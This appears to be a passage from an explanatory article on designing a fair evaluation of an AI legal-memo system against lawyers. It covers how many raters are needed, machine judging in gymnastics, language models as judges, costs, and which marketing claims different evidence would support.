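The right number of raters per item depends on the claim, so ten won't suit every test. The memo claim concerns how often judges prefer the system, so the number of questions matters more than the number of raters per question. A claim about how divided lawyers are would need larger panels. A total of 1,000 ratings may also be too few. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the dataset and measure. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that, in simulations of image labelling, extra raters improved agreement less after about six to eight. Splitting raters into two equal camps with different conventions lowered agreement even when there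 were more raters.

A comparison may also need more ratings when each judge scores many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the habits that raters carry from one item to the next. For comments that people had rated in batches of 20, this raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled it on three others.

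The memo test has the same weakness if only a few people do all the judging. Suppose judges' leanings for or against AI have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 12 judges, those leanings alone create a margin of error of 8.5 points, however many questions each judge answers. With 120 judges, the margin falls to 2.7 points. The organisers therefore recruit 120 lawyers and give each ten questions.

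### Can a machine do the judging?

Gymnastics has used Fujitsu's Judging Support System alongside its judges since 2019. The system locates a gymnast's joints and uses their positions to identify each element. At the 2019 world championships it covered only the difficulty score, in four of the ten events, according to NDTV. By 2023 it covered every apparatus, but judges consulted it only for appeals and blocked scores, Government Technology reports. In a letter before the Jakarta world championships, FIG's men's technical committee announced that it would expand the system's use to support the difficulty judges.

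FIG points out that the system doesn't get tired and applies the same standard from morning until late at night. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and Allen, Fenton and Parry, in *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, found very little literature that evaluated the technology.

The use of the Fujitsu Judging Support System at the 2026 world championships in Rotterdam was controversial. In *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), a coach's blog post that supports the experiment, McCharles says that the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. McCharles assumed that it had made judging of straight and folded body positions harsher, so that gymnasts lost credit for skills that judges had accepted weeks earlier. That is one coach's inference, but a new judge, human or machine, can change the standard, and scores from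 before and after the change are then no longer comparable. In *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026), McCharles reports that the judging expert Hardy Fink sent the federation a long list of concerns and suggested improvements.

The federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, wants to reduce errors by having AI help judge the 2028 Olympics, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026). He has also described a future without human judges as a dream. In *Watanabe* (2026), McCharles suggests leaving heights, distances and angles to computers and artistry to people. A similar division would suit legal memos. Software can check that cited cases exist, quotations are exact and sums add up, while lawyers decide whether the advice is good.

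Language models can attempt the overall judgement too. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three tasks with increasingly clear standards. In the first, it rated the chief executives of America's S&P 500 companies. Like many human managers, it avoided low marks. It was told to give the lowest mark to the worst fifth, but gave it to only 0.2%. Rating five executives at a time raised the share only to 0.8%.

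In the second task, the model rated job applications that it had written at five levels of quality. On an ordinary five-point scale, its ratings were off by an average of 0.75 levels when it saw one application at a time and 0.51 when it saw five together. Seeing several at once helped, but the differences may have been unusually easy for the model to recognise because it had created them.

The third task had a correct answer. Workers had typed the text from 100 images, spread over ten pages. Raters saw a worker's result on one page and estimated the worker's overall score. The average worker got 42.5% right, so the best estimate for someone who got 30% on one page lies between those figures. The model estimated about 36%. Humans also gave such workers about 36% on average, but with much more variation, and about 45% when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. The bonus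 did not affect the model's estimates. The model's typical error was about 9 points smaller than the humans' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one.

The model was clearly better than people at combining a noisy number with an average, and less inclined to be kind. A legal memo doesn't come with such a number, so judging it is more like rating the executives or the applications. The human results also suggest that judges might be kinder to the lawyers if they knew that the lawyers receive a bonus for winning, so the organisers should not tell them about it.

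A panel of models won't necessarily fix one model's mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading models decide whether one statement followed from another. They made so many of the same mistakes that their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. The best single model did at least as well as the full panel.

The organisers can still test a model as an extra judge by having it judge every pair, including the human-against-human controls, and comparing its choices with the panel's. If its choices match the panel's when lawyers wrote both memos, but favour the system's memos by 12 points more than the panel's do, the model may be biased towards AI writing. It may also have detected something that the panel missed, so the research lawyers should check a sample of those disagreements before anyone relies on its verdicts.

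### What would it cost, and what could the company say?

The main test needs 1,200 memos from lawyers, which cost £1.8 million at £1,500 each. Judging adds £720,000 if a judge takes three hours to rank four memos. The qualifying round would cost roughly £470,000, which brings the total to about £3 million. Checking the accuracy of a random quarter of the memos would add about £300,000 if each memo takes half a day.

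The work could take months, and by then the company may have a newer system. The organisers can test that system against the same lawyers' memos, as long as they have kept the memos private. Judges should rank the old memos again alongside the new ones, because standards may have changed, but reusing the lawyers' memos would still save most of the money.

It is much cheaper to test the weaker claim that judges prefer the system's memos to an ordinary lawyer's. A test with 100 questions, one ordinary lawyer's memo for each and one judge would cost about £170,000 and have a margin of error of about 10 points. A 65% win rate would be enough to support that claim, but it wouldn't show how the system compares with the best lawyers.

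| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The system wins 62% on 50 questions | "Judges preferred our system's memos in a small test, but the lead could be due to chance" |
| It has a clear lead, but the lawyers had less time or the judges recognised its style | "Judges preferred our system's memos to these lawyers' memos under these conditions" |
| It has a clear lead over randomly chosen practitioners under matched conditions, larger than any measured bias | "Specialists prefer our system's memos to a typical experienced practitioner's on this kind of question" |
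| Its memos are also at least as accurate, and its predictions of court rulings are at least as good | "Our system writes better memos than a typical experienced practitioner on this kind of question" |
| It also has a clearly better record than every top performer and beats each of them directly | "Our system is superhuman at this kind of memo, compared with the best lawyers tested" |

Given the invented results above, the company could say that its system writes better memos than a typical experienced practitioner, if the bias tests, accuracy checks and court rulings support that claim. It could not call the system superhuman, because of Lawyer A's record.
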